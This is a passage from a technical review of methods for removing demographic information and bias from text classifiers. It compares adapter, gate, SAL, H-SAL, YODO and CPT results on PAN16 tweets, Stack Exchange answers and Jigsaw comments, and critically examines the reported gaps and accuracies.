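*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) inserts small networks called adapters into BERT. One adapter learns the task, and a separate adapter for each attribute learns to remove that attribute. A fusion layer then learns to combine their outputs while the adapters stay fixed.

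Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, multiply each number in BERT's vectors by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 − log₂(1 + ω) / (1 + eˣ)

The network calculates x from the text, and the user sets ω. If x is −2, the gate lets through 12% of the number at ω = 1, 48% at ω = 0.5 and all of it at ω = 0. The user can therefore choose how much to remove without retraining.

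The table shows percentages for the standard-sized BERT. "Added" means that the researchers trained the two modules separately and then used both.

| Method | Removed | Accuracy | Gender recovered | Age recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | nothing | 93.5 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| Modules trained afterwards | gender | 93.7 | 57.0 | 45.4 |
| | age | 93.7 | 63.7 | 31.7 |
| | both, added | 92.3 | 57.7 | 32.0 |
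| | both, trained jointly | 93.6 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| Modules trained in parallel | gender | 93.5 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| | age | 93.5 | 53.8 | 30.1 |
| | both, added | 93.5 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| | both, trained jointly | 93.8 | 52.3 | 28.3 |
| Kumar and colleagues | nothing | 92.3 | 70.0 | 42.9 |
| Adapter fusion | gender | 92.3 | 52.8 | 28.1 |
| | age | 92.1 | 59.2 | 21.2 |
| | both | 92.4 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
| Masoudian and colleagues | nothing | 93.6 | 69.6 | 42.3 |
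| Gates | gender | 93.8 | 55.3 | – |
| | age | 93.8 | – | 21.3 |

Leakage can be compared only within each experiment because the teams measure it differently. For example, Masoudian and colleagues average the results from all five of their second classifiers, while the other two teams report the best of five.

Removing either attribute alone changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. With parallel training, the gender module changed 0.01% of BERT's weights, or about 11,000, while the age module reached the limit of 1%. So removing an attribute can require changing many more weights without reducing accuracy more. Age may need a larger module partly because it has five groups.

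Removing one attribute also hid much of the other. In the parallel version, the gender module reduced age leakage from 53.6% to 32.2%, nearly as much as the age module did. Hauzenberger and colleagues see this as a sign that age and gender are correlated in the data. Alternatively, training may discard most information the task does not need, including an author's age, because predicting mentions requires only a yes-or-no answer.

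The task may also be easier than it looks. In Masoudian and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa reached 98.5% accuracy, and 98.4% after either attribute was removed. Deleting a user name may leave a trace such as a double space, which RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps and BERT's ignores. If the models rely on such traces, they can lose demographic information with almost no loss of accuracy, and the result may not hold for a task that depends more on what people write.

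Some simpler methods did worse. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a single adapter trained for both the task and the removal lost 3.5 points when removing age but gained one when removing gender. The same kind of adapter lost only 0.3 points for age in Masoudian and colleagues' tests. Hauzenberger and colleagues' adapter reached only 87.3% without debiasing, but 92.2% when trained to remove both attributes. The settings evidently matter more here than which attribute is removed.

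INLP, the method that repeatedly deletes directions, shows the largest difference between age and gender. In Kumar and colleagues' test, accuracy was 69.4% after INLP removed gender and 49.8%, no better than guessing, after it removed age. INLP probably started from frozen vectors, in which case comparing these figures with 92% exaggerates both losses. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured an F-score of about 72 with frozen BERT, so removing gender probably lowered performance by about three points and removing age by more than twenty. Each round of INLP can delete up to five directions for age, which has five groups, but only one for gender.

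Low leakage does not guarantee equal error rates. Masoudian and colleagues found that removing an attribute did not necessarily reduce the true-positive gap. They mention slight reductions for biographies and for a set of hate speech tweets, but not for PAN16. Individual predictions can also change while accuracy stays stable. In one of their examples, the model detected a mention in a man's tweet and still detected it with the age gate fully on, but missed it with the gender gate fully on.

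### When two removals interfere

When the age and gender modules were trained afterwards, using both together lowered accuracy to 92.3%, although each alone had left it at 93.7%. That is roughly 420 more errors on about 30,000 test tweets. Joint training avoided this loss and also hid gender better.

One way this can happen is through duplicate information. Suppose m is 1 for a mention and −1 otherwise, g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and a is 1 for older authors and −1 for younger ones. A vector contains two numbers:

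(m + 0.5g, m + 0.5a)

Deleting the first number removes gender, and deleting the second removes age. Either number is enough to tell whether the tweet is a mention, so deleting just one doesn't reduce accuracy, but deleting both leaves nothing to classify with. With joint training, this problem at least appears during training, so the network can learn to store the answer somewhere else.

Separately trained modules can also undo each other. Suppose a weight of 0.6 lets gender information through, and the gender module subtracts 0.6 from it. The age module, trained on the original model, may subtract 0.6 from the same weight because that also hides some age information. Applied together, they change the weight to −0.6. The gender information is then back with its sign reversed, and a new classifier can use it as well as before.

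Results on BERT-Mini, which has only 11 million weights, look like this kind of interference:

| BERT-Mini, parallel training | Accuracy | Gender recovered | Age recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.5 | 64.8 | 46.8 |
| Gender module | 91.6 | 55.9 | 41.7 |
| Age module | 91.3 | 61.3 | 37.6 |
| Both modules added | 91.4 | 60.7 | 39.6 |
| Both trained jointly | 91.3 | 55.5 | 33.7 |

In BERT-Mini, adding the age module cancelled more than half of the gender module's effect on gender leakage. Accuracy hardly changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. The standard-sized BERT did not have this problem, perhaps because its tiny gender module seldom changed the same weights as the age module. BERT-Mini's modules could change up to 5% of the weights.

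Masoudian and colleagues multiply the age and gender gates together, and on BERT-Mini they found that adjusting one attribute's gate changed the leakage of the other attribute. One of the settings with the least overall leakage had the age gate fully on and the gender gate at ω = 0.1.

Joint training is usually safer, but it can also fail. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT-Mini to remove both attributes, gender leakage was 59.1%, against 54.6% when they removed only gender. On the larger BERT, joint fine-tuning left age leakage at 27.4%, against 21.9% when they removed only age. They write that joint fine-tuning could not remove age, but this overstates the failure, since leakage started at 42.3%. Their fusion layer avoided the problem, but it has to learn each combination of attributes. It also gave nearly all the weight to the task adapter rather than the debiasing adapters,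 so the fusion layer itself may be doing much of the removal.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had the opposite experience with the scrubber. On tweets with both labels, these were the F-scores for recovering each attribute:

| Removed | Age recovered | Gender recovered | Mention F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.5 | 69.3 | 88.6 |
| Age | 61.5 | 62.6 | 88.7 |
| Gender | 60.6 | 64.2 | 88.6 |
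| Both | 53.8 | 54.4 | 88.6 |

Removing age and gender together worked much better than removing either one alone, without hurting task performance. Oddly, removing age hid gender better than removing gender did, and removing gender hid age better than removing age did, so the two rows may be swapped. Unlike the harm scores that Lin and colleagues reported for general-purpose methods, these runs measure how removing one attribute affects another.

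### Groups defined by both attributes

A classifier can have the same true-positive rate for women and men, and for younger and older authors, but different rates for younger women and younger men. Suppose it finds 90% of the mentions by younger women and older men but only 70% of those by older women and younger men. If the four groups have equally many mentions, it finds 80% for each gender and each age group, so both true-positive gaps are zero.

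*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) compares debiasing each attribute independently with debiasing the combined groups. It uses the term "gerrymandering" for attempts to make a model fairer to one group that make it less fair to another. According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), the comparison covered two debiasing techniques and found that methods based on independent groups were prone to gerrymandering. Gains on single attributes therefore do not reliably carry over to combined groups. The survey also describes a wider 2022 benchmark, in which Lalor and colleagues tested language models and debiasing methods for intersectional bias (bias against combined groups) on ten tasks and five demographic groups.

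Debiasing for separate attributes can increase bias against groups defined by a combination of them. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) reports that, in word vectors, adding or averaging the directions for individual biases and then removing the result left more bias against groups defined by both gender and race than no debiasing at all. Combining the directions nonlinearly worked best, which suggests that the bias against a combined group is not simply the sum of the separate biases.

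Erasing the combination can also require a loss of accuracy that erasing each attribute does not. Suppose these are the shares of tweets that contain a mention, in four groups of equal size:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 40% |
| Older | 40% | 80% |

Women, men, younger authors and older authors all have a base rate of 60%, so a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity for age and for gender. In principle, then, removing either attribute need not reduce accuracy. But if the representation must also hide which of the four age-gender groups an author belongs to, the classifier has to flag the same share of each group. The argument behind Zhao and Gordon's lower bound then limits its accuracy to at most 80%.

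None of the BERT experiments on PAN16 checked for this, since they measured leakage for age and gender separately. A simple test would be to train a second classifier to predict all ten combinations of age group and gender, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) points out that k attributes with two groups each produce 2ᵏ combined groups, or sixteen for the four attributes in the hate speech corpus. In PAN16, women aged 65 or over might be only one or two people, and their error rate would mostly reflect how those individuals write.

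## Answer ratings on Stack Exchange: country and gender

In the hate speech tweets, an author's country was recorded only as inside or outside the language's main country, and some test sets were small. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that compares five countries on much more text. It uses BERT and two larger models to predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, received a good rating. On the programming site Stack Overflow, removing country information cut the true-positive gap from 11.5 to 3.4 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Removing gender information had little measurable effect, partly because most gender samples are too small to show an improvement.

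### The answers and their authors

The benchmark covers four communities: Stack Overflow, Mathematics, Super User (computer hardware and software) and English (the language). Each example is a question's title and one answer. Users vote answers up or down, and an answer counts as helpful if its score is at least 2, or at least 3 in the English community. Half the answers in each sample are helpful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

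Shao and colleagues took each author's country from the location in the user profile and kept the five most common countries in each community. The United States, Britain and Canada are among the five in all four communities. They guessed gender by looking up the author's first name in lists of babies named in England and Wales since 1996, then kept about as many answers by women as by men. These lists suit an international site poorly because, for example, "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in England but a man's name in Italy.

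| Community | Country: training answers | Country: test answers | Smallest country in test | Gender: training answers | Gender: test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 128,135 | 34,852 | 3,994 | 5,788 | 1,708 |
| Mathematics | 77,172 | 24,287 | 2,082 | 7,232 | 2,280 |
| Super User | 21,859 | 6,529 | 566 | 912 | 376 |
| English | 11,515 | 3,386 | 118 | 1,232 | 532 |

The published counts are labeled "users" but are almost certainly counts of answers, because every Super User accuracy for gender corresponds to a whole number of correct predictions out of 376. No author appears in both the training and test data, so a classifier can't do well by recognizing individual writers, which was a concern with PAN16.

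All three models (BERT, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion) stay frozen, and a logistic regression predicts helpfulness from their vectors. The gap between countries is twice the standard deviation of their true-positive rates, since five rates have no single difference. If three countries have a rate of 60% and two have 70%, the gap is 9.8 points. For two groups, this formula gives the difference between their rates. Shao and colleagues calculate the gap for helpful and for unhelpful answers and take the root mean square of the two.

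### Spectral attribute removal

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) deletes the directions in which the vectors vary most with the group. Let x be an answer's vector and z a list of five numbers, with a 1 for the author's country and a 0 for each of the others. After subtracting the averages from both, SAL calculates their cross-covariance over n answers:

Ω = (1/n) Σ x zᵀ

For BERT this is a table with 768 rows and five columns, which shows how each number in the vector varies with each country. Singular value decomposition then splits the table into three parts:

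Ω = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in BERT's vector space, ordered by how strongly they vary with country. SAL removes the first k of them, written U_k, from every vector:

x̂ = x − U_k U_kᵀ x

The cross-covariance is (1, 0) for the four example tweets used earlier to explain INLP, with z = 1 for AAE tweets and z = −1 for SAE tweets. SAL therefore immediately finds the better direction that INLP missed.

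*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) found a similar difference on frozen BERT vectors of biographies. INLP lowered the accuracy of occupation predictions from 80% to 69% and the gender gap from 21 to 6 points. SAL lowered accuracy only to 78% and the gap to 9 points, and it took a third of a second to calculate, while INLP took 35 minutes. Like INLP, SAL only stops linear classifiers from recovering gender. On word vectors, nonlinear classifiers could still recover it after SAL had removed 30 directions.

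### Profile text in place of labels

SAL needs to know each training author's country or gender, which a company may not have or may not be allowed to store. H-SAL, the new method in the 2026 paper, uses the "About me" text in the author's profile instead. It replaces z with h, the vector of that text:

Ω = (1/n) Σ x hᵀ

In one profile from the English community, the user mentions a linguistics degree and being a native speaker of American English. Such details can reveal an author's country without a country label. Because h has hundreds of numbers instead of five, H-SAL can remove many more directions than SAL. Shao and colleagues removed 50 directions with H-SAL and one per group with SAL, which meant five for country and two for gender.

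They also prove a limited guarantee. Suppose a removed direction has a correlation of a with some feature of the profiles, and that feature has a correlation of b with the protected attribute. If all the correlations are non-negative, the removed direction's correlation with the attribute is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 this is 0.46, but with both at 0.6 it is negative and guarantees nothing. Even a high value only means that H-SAL removes some information about the attribute, and much may remain in other directions.

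H-SAL also removes anything else that answers and profiles have in common, such as an author's profession or expertise, even though these may be good reasons to expect a helpful answer.

### Results for country

The main results are averages over the three models. These averages hide some differences, so the table also gives BERT's results separately. Each cell shows accuracy followed by the true-positive gap.

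| Community | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, average | 67.4 / 11.5 | 67.0 / 10.8 | 66.8 / 3.4 | 65.1 / 2.0 |
| Stack Overflow, BERT | 66.4 / 10.7 | 66.0 / 9.3 | 66.1 / 3.5 | 64.2 / 1.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 61.0 / 9.7 | 60.9 / 9.3 | 60.9 / 7.1 | 57.1 / 4.2 |
| Mathematics, BERT | 60.0 / 12.8 | 59.5 / 11.1 | 59.9 / 10.9 | 56.0 / 5.0 |
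| Super User, average | 63.4 / 7.0 | 63.2 / 6.9 | 63.1 / 3.0 | 62.5 / 3.5 |
| Super User, BERT | 63.5 / 3.6 | 63.6 / 2.7 | 63.2 / 2.3 | 62.9 / 3.0 |
| English, average | 59.3 / 10.1 | 59.3 / 9.2 | 59.5 / 9.8 | 57.8 / 9.4 |
| English, BERT | 61.3 / 13.0 | 61.3 / 9.9 | 60.8 / 11.9 | 59.7 / 6.3 |

SAL never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Similarly, when Shao and colleagues used an extension of SAL in 2025 to erase country from the hate speech tweets, accuracy fell by half a point on average.

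H-SAL narrowed the gap further on Stack Overflow and Mathematics, but it also reduced accuracy more. On Mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, more than a third of the classifier's original 11-point advantage over guessing.

Shao and colleagues conclude that profile text is often as good a signal as the demographic label, or better. But H-SAL removes ten times as many directions as SAL does for country, and the comparison looks different when both remove five. These are averages over the three models again:

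| Community | SAL, 5 directions | H-SAL, 5 | H-SAL, 24 | H-SAL, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 66.8 / 3.4 | 65.7 / 3.2 | 65.4 / 2.4 | 65.1 / 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 60.9 / 7.1 | 58.7 / 8.4 | 57.9 / 4.1 | 57.1 / 4.2 |
| Super User | 63.1 / 3.0 | 62.7 / 3.7 | 62.5 / 4.0 | 62.5 / 3.5 |
| English | 59.5 / 9.8 | 59.4 / 7.4 | 58.4 / 7.4 | 57.8 / 9.4 |

With five directions each, SAL was fairer and more accurate on Mathematics and Super User, and on Stack Overflow it was 1.1 points more accurate with almost the same gap. Country labels are probably worth using when they are available. Without them, 24 directions seem better than 50 on Mathematics, where the extra 26 lowered accuracy by another 0.8 points without narrowing the gap.

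### What random removal costs

Any projection discards part of the vector, so some of the lost accuracy might be unrelated to demographic information. To check this, Shao and colleagues also removed randomly chosen directions. Removing five changed the average accuracy on the country data by at most 0.1 points, so SAL's loss of 0.6 points on Stack Overflow comes from the particular directions it removes rather than their number.

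Removing 50 random directions lowered accuracy by 0.3 or 0.4 points on Stack Overflow and by 0.2 points or less elsewhere. H-SAL's accuracy loss was larger by about 2 points on Stack Overflow, 3.8 on Mathematics, 0.7 on Super User and 1.5 on English, and the number of directions removed doesn't explain that difference.

Some of this drop in accuracy probably comes from losing information unrelated to demographics. Fifty random directions are only 6.5% of BERT's 768 dimensions and 1.2% of the 4,096 in the larger models, and a random direction usually carries little of what distinguishes one text from another. H-SAL selects directions that vary strongly with the profiles, which probably carry much more information of every kind. A stricter control would shuffle the profiles among the authors and then run H-SAL as usual. H-SAL would still favour directions with a lot of variation, but they would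 have no real connection to the authors.

On Mathematics, SAL narrowed BERT's gap from 12.8 to 10.9 points, but the random control, which removed 50 random directions, narrowed it to 11.1. The evidence that SAL made BERT fairer there is therefore weak, although SAL needed to remove far fewer directions. On Stack Overflow, SAL clearly did better than the control, with a gap of 3.5 points compared with 9.3.

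### Why the English community resists correction

In the English community, no method moved the average country gap far from 10 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that profiles there contain weaker signs of location, or that these signs are more entangled with the content of the answers. Weak signs in the profiles can't be the main reason, because SAL doesn't use profiles and didn't change the gap much either. Llama's vectors of the English profiles also predicted country correctly 67% of the time, the highest for any model in any community, although such figures are hard to compare because the mix of countries differs between communities.

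A likelier reason is the size of the groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that scores for the spread between groups are too high on average, because random errors in each group's rate add to the spread. For the variance, they give an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

The sampling variance is large for small groups, and the two smallest countries in the English test set have only 118 and 161 answers. The formula gives an estimate of the gap a classifier would typically show if it treated all five countries alike. The estimates below assume that half of each country's answers are helpful and that the classifier gets 60% of them right.

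| Community | Gap expected from chance alone | No erasure | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1.7 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Super User | 3.8 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| English | 7.7 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

With H-SAL, the gap on Stack Overflow and Super User was about as large as chance would produce, so there may be no gap left to remove. In the English community, chance would produce most of the measured gap, and no erasure method can remove that part. The gap expected from chance is probably larger than estimated, because several answers by the same person are not independent.

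Noise would also explain why the results differ across the three models. H-SAL cut BERT's English gap from 13.0 to 6.3 points, raised Llama's from 6.5 to 10.9 and left Mistral's nearly unchanged. Removing random directions, which should not improve fairness, cut BERT's gap by three points.

Small groups make both the correction and the measurement less reliable. One country has only 308 training answers, so its average vector may reflect the habits of a few prolific authors. None of those authors appear in the test set, so removing the direction derived from that vector may not help.

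### Attributes tied to the rating

SAL could also fail, even with plenty of data, because erasure can create true-positive gaps when base rates differ. Equalizing only the groups' average vectors, as SAL does, is enough to cause such gaps. Suppose 60% of one country's answers and 40% of another's are helpful, and a classifier scores helpful answers one unit higher than unhelpful ones in both countries. Equalizing the two countries' average scores then makes helpful answers from the second country score 0.2 units higher than helpful answers from the first.

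He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for two groups and two labels. If the attribute and the label are associated, a representation can't have equal group averages both overall and within each label unless it loses all linear information about the label. They propose removing only the differences within each label. They tested this method on chest X-rays, where 88% of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. It recovered most of the AUC that a linear classifier had lost after ordinary linear erasure.

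Erasure can reduce accuracy sharply when the attribute and the label are closely tied. In 2025, Shao and colleagues used SAL on an earlier Stack Exchange dataset to remove an author's reputation, a score that depends largely on the same votes that decide whether an answer is helpful. They compared the top 1% of users with the bottom 98%. With multilingual BERT, accuracy fell by 4.3 points in English, 11.9 in Russian and 19.6 in Portuguese. On the 2026 benchmark, which splits authors into two equal groups by reputation, the average loss was 0.8 to 1.3 points. Country has no such direct link to votes, which probably helps to explain why SAL could remove it with little loss of accuracy.

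### Why gender offers little to gain

The average gender gap on Stack Overflow was 0.3 points before any erasure, so a debiasing method had little room to reduce it. All three kinds of erasure made it slightly larger.

| Community | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, average | 56.7 / 0.3 | 55.9 / 0.8 | 56.1 / 0.8 | 54.3 / 1.5 |
| Stack Overflow, BERT | 55.7 / 0.5 | 55.0 / 1.7 | 56.1 / 1.2 | 53.3 / 0.8 |
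| Mathematics, average | 54.7 / 2.8 | 55.0 / 2.8 | 55.1 / 2.8 | 53.3 / 1.4 |
| Mathematics, BERT | 57.3 / 2.9 | 56.8 / 2.2 | 57.6 / 1.8 | 54.1 / 0.9 |
| Super User, average | 58.8 / 11.6 | 57.2 / 10.7 | 59.1 / 11.6 | 58.1 / 10.4 |
| Super User, BERT | 58.2 / 6.1 | 54.8 / 4.4 | 58.8 / 5.0 | 55.9 / 6.7 |
| English, average | 54.3 / 9.9 | 52.9 / 11.7 | 54.4 / 9.8 | 52.4 / 9.5 |
| English, BERT | 53.9 / 6.7 | 52.4 / 8.9 | 53.8 / 7.8 | 51.3 / 9.5 |

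Some independent evidence suggests that gender has little effect on which answers people choose on Stack Overflow. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) used language models to pick the best answer to questions that both women and men had answered, without showing the models who wrote each one. Askers accepted a man's answer when the models preferred a woman's about as often as the reverse, with differences below two percentage points. But men's answers had a higher average score (2.04 against 1.69), and the benchmark's helpfulness label depends on scores rather than acceptance.

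The 0.3-point gap is partly luck, though. With 854 test answers per gender, an unbiased classifier would typically show a gap of about three points by chance, so the real gap could be a few points. On Super User and English, chance would typically produce gaps of about seven and six points, so H-SAL's improvements of 1.2 and 0.4 points there are far too small to count as evidence.

Errors in the gender labels make any real gender gap look smaller. When Amendola and colleagues checked a different name-based tool against human judgments, about 80% of the users it labelled as women and 90% of those it labelled as men were correctly labelled. If the mislabelled users all belonged to the other gender, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 7. The benchmark's lists of English and Welsh names may be less accurate than that tool.

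The accuracy losses are just as uncertain. On Super User, BERT lost nine correct predictions out of 376 with H-SAL and thirteen when random directions were removed. SAL changed average accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.4 points across the four communities, so nothing suggests that removing gender lowers accuracy more than removing country. H-SAL's losses can't be used to compare the two, because H-SAL uses neither label and its country and gender results differ only in the answers it was trained and tested on.

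The low accuracies are better explained by the amount of training data than by the "intrinsically harder" task that Shao and colleagues cite. The task is the same one as for country, but the Stack Overflow classifier had 5,788 training answers instead of 128,135. Only about 11% of the answerers in Amendola and colleagues' data were women, so keeping equal numbers of women and men means discarding most of the men's answers. Training on all the answers and balancing only the test set would give a more useful classifier and a better chance of seeing whether it treats women and men differently.

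## Toxic comments: choosing how much accuracy to give up

Most debiasing methods produce a single classifier with a fixed accuracy and a fixed gap between groups. Two methods from 2025 let the user choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. On comments that mention race, one of them, CPT, reduced its gap score from 7.9 to 3.5 while losing 1.1 points of accuracy. Reducing the score further to 2.6 lowered accuracy by another 2.3 points.

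### Groups that a comment mentions

The experiments use the comments that Borkan and colleagues released, usually called the Jigsaw dataset after the Google unit behind it. They come from Civil Comments, a platform that English-language news sites used until 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), about ten annotators rated each comment, and 8% of the comments are toxic. A classifier that flags nothing is therefore 92% accurate.

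The identity labels on some of these comments record the groups that the text mentions, so an insult aimed at Muslims gets the label "Muslim" whoever wrote it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) misreads these labels as commenters' disclosures of their own identity.

A false-positive gap on this data therefore shows that a classifier removes more harmless discussion of one group than of another. It doesn't show that the classifier treats authors from that group differently. A program can usually identify which group a new comment mentions from the text alone, which makes some corrections easier. But one comment can mention several groups. Toxicity is also more common in comments about some groups than others, so demographic parity can require the classifier to make errors.

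### From a penalty weight to a curve

The usual way to trade accuracy for fairness is to add the gap to the training objective:

L = L_class + A × L_fair

With a penalty weight A of zero, training ignores the gap. Training a new classifier for each of several values of A gives a series of points, which together trace a trade-off curve. Some points on the best possible curve are out of reach for any A, though. Suppose only three classifiers are possible:

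| Classifier | Error rate (%) | Gap (points) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 10 | 20 + 10A |
| Q | 24 | 6 | 24 + 6A |
| R | 26 | 0 | 26 |

P has the lowest sum when A is below 0.6, and R has the lowest when A is above 0.6. Q never has the lowest sum, although neither P nor R is better on both scores. This matters less if the classifier is allowed to use randomness. Applying P to a random third of the comments and R to the rest gives a 24% error rate, the same as Q's, and a gap of at most 3.3 points. However, two identical comments could then get different labels, which a moderator might find hard to defend.

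Hypervolume summarizes a set of classifiers in one number, the area between their points and a reference point that stands for a bad result. With a reference point of 40% error and a 20-point gap, P covers 20 × 10 = 200 and R covers 14 × 20 = 280. They share 140, so together they cover 340. Adding Q raises the total only to 348.

The choice of reference point can change the ranking. If the reference point moves to 30% error, P covers 100 and R only 80, so P now ranks above R. A useless classifier can also get a high hypervolume, because a classifier with no gap covers a large area unless its error rate is as high as the reference point's.

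Even a carefully drawn trade-off curve can be unreliable. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of penalty methods, trained classifiers on BERT vectors of the Jigsaw comments and found that fairness scores varied more between runs than performance did. *Fair Mixup* (2021) retrained each model ten times on new splits of comments that mention Black or Asian people, and the curves of the ordinary penalty methods still fluctuated.

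### YODO: one model for a range of trade-offs

Tracing a curve normally means training many classifiers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, propose a method, YODO, that trains only one. It has two sets of weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and the user blends them:

θ = (1 − α) ω₁ + α ω₂

For each training batch, YODO picks a random α between 0 and 1, blends the weights, and calculates L_class + α L_fair. If g is the gradient of this loss, ω₁ receives (1 − α)g and ω₂ receives αg. Batches with a small α therefore mostly train ω₁, with little emphasis on fairness, while batches with a large α mostly train ω₂. Another term in the objective keeps the two sets of weights from becoming too similar. After training, the user can choose any α without retraining.

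Blending the weights of two separately trained networks does not work. Han and colleagues found that the network halfway between them had a high error rate. One reason is that two networks can store the same feature in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. YODO avoids this by training the blends themselves.

On a set of US employment records, training took 4.25 seconds with YODO and 3.53 seconds with one ordinary network. Han and colleagues write that covering 100 levels of fairness would take 3.53 seconds with YODO and 425 seconds with separate networks, but they seem to have switched the two times. It should be 4.25 seconds against 353, which is still a large saving.

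For the Jigsaw comments, Han and colleagues froze BERT and trained a small network on its vectors, with gender or race as the protected attribute. They compared one YODO model with 20 separately trained models for each competing method. As α rose, the error rate rose gradually and the parity gap shrank. The text experiment needed a stronger penalty than the others, with the best results at A of 2 or more, compared with 1 on census records. These results are published only as charts, so it is hard to give the exact loss of accuracy for a given gap.

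Like YODO, the earlier *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) estimates the whole curve from one model. It adds confidence intervals to account for limited data, so a user can tell whether a difference between two points might be noise.

YODO's penalty can miss differences in how often comments about each group are flagged, because it compares the groups' average predicted probabilities. Suppose every comment about one group gets a probability of 0.3, while 30% of comments about another group get 1 and the rest get 0. Both averages are 0.3, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags no comments about the first group and 30% of those about the second.

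### CPT: steering training towards a chosen balance

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, train a separate model for each balance but try to match the chosen balance more precisely. The user sets the balance as a ratio of fairness loss to classification loss. A ratio of 2:1 favours accuracy because it allows more unfairness, while 1:3 favours fairness. Their method, CPT, first reduces whichever loss is too high for the ratio. Once the ratio is close to its target, CPT reduces both losses together while keeping the ratio there.

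To reduce both the classification loss and the fairness loss, CPT combines their gradients into the shortest possible weighted average. If the classification gradient is (2, 0) and the fairness gradient is (−1, 1), the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the average is (0.2, 0.6). A small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses equally. With equal weights, the average would be (0.5, 0.5), and a small step opposite to it would reduce the classification loss but leave the fairness loss unchanged.

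Small groups make the fairness gradient unreliable. Only 183 of the 19,060 training comments are toxic and mention Asian people, so about 29% of random batches of 128 contain none. CPT therefore averages gradients over successive batches. It also ignores the gradients of weights close to zero, which mostly add noise.

The experiment covered four racial groups and used a small sentence encoder instead of BERT. Toxic comments make up about half of the training data, so guessing is about 50% accurate. The table compares CPT with the ordinary weighted sum and with EPO, an earlier method that also follows a chosen ratio. Each cell shows accuracy and then the gap score, both averaged over four random seeds. The gap score adds up the groups' deviations from the overall true-positive and false-positive rates.

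| Ratio | Weighted sum | EPO | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 74.83 / 7.40 | 73.94 / 4.92 | 73.20 / 7.86 |
| 3:2 | 74.42 / 6.70 | 74.43 / 5.30 | 72.53 / 5.28 |
| 1:1 | 74.35 / 5.86 | 73.63 / 6.69 | 72.09 / 3.47 |
| 2:3 | 74.20 / 5.13 | 73.66 / 5.08 | 71.39 / 2.81 |
| 1:2 | 74.05 / 5.14 | 73.38 / 4.84 | 70.78 / 2.58 |
| 1:3 | 50.80 / 0.11 | 73.09 / 5.54 | 69.80 / 2.55 |

CPT is the only one of the three methods that shrinks the gap at every step without reducing the classifier to guessing. With the weighted sum, accuracy drops from 74% to chance at the last weight, although a weight between the last two might have produced a useful classifier.

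CPT offers better control, but it is useful mainly for gaps below about 5. At a gap of about 5, the weighted sum and EPO are both almost two points more accurate. Even at smaller gaps, a version of CPT without the averaged gradients did better than CPT's three most fairness-oriented settings on both accuracy and gap, reaching 71.55% accuracy and a gap of 1.74 at a ratio of 1:1. But that version was hard to control, and its gap grew to 4.39 at a ratio of 1:2.

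On the comments, the hypervolume was 0.73 for CPT, 0.72 for EPO and 0.53 for the weighted sum. Du and colleagues calculate hypervolumes from the losses, with a reference point that favours fairness, so a method with a higher hypervolume can still have lower accuracy and a larger gap. In a second experiment, on biographies from five medical occupations, a simpler method had 90.5% accuracy and a gap of 7.2, while CPT at 1:1 had 85.3% accuracy and a gap of 7.8. Yet CPT's hypervolume was 0.54, compared with 0.33 for the simpler method, partly because CPT's other settings covered a wider range, down to a gap of 4.3 at 75.8% accuracy.

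A good overall balance between accuracy and fairness can also hide a bad result for one label. In a small sample of biographies, CPT identified five of ten male surgeons and four of ten female surgeons when set to favour accuracy, but only one of ten in each group when set to favour fairness.

### Penalizing reliance on identity words

A different approach is to stop the classifier from relying on words such as "black" or "she". Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, do this with explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. One such method, occlusion, hides a word and measures how much the predicted probability changes. During training, the researchers multiply the average contribution of the identity words by a penalty weight and add the result to the loss.

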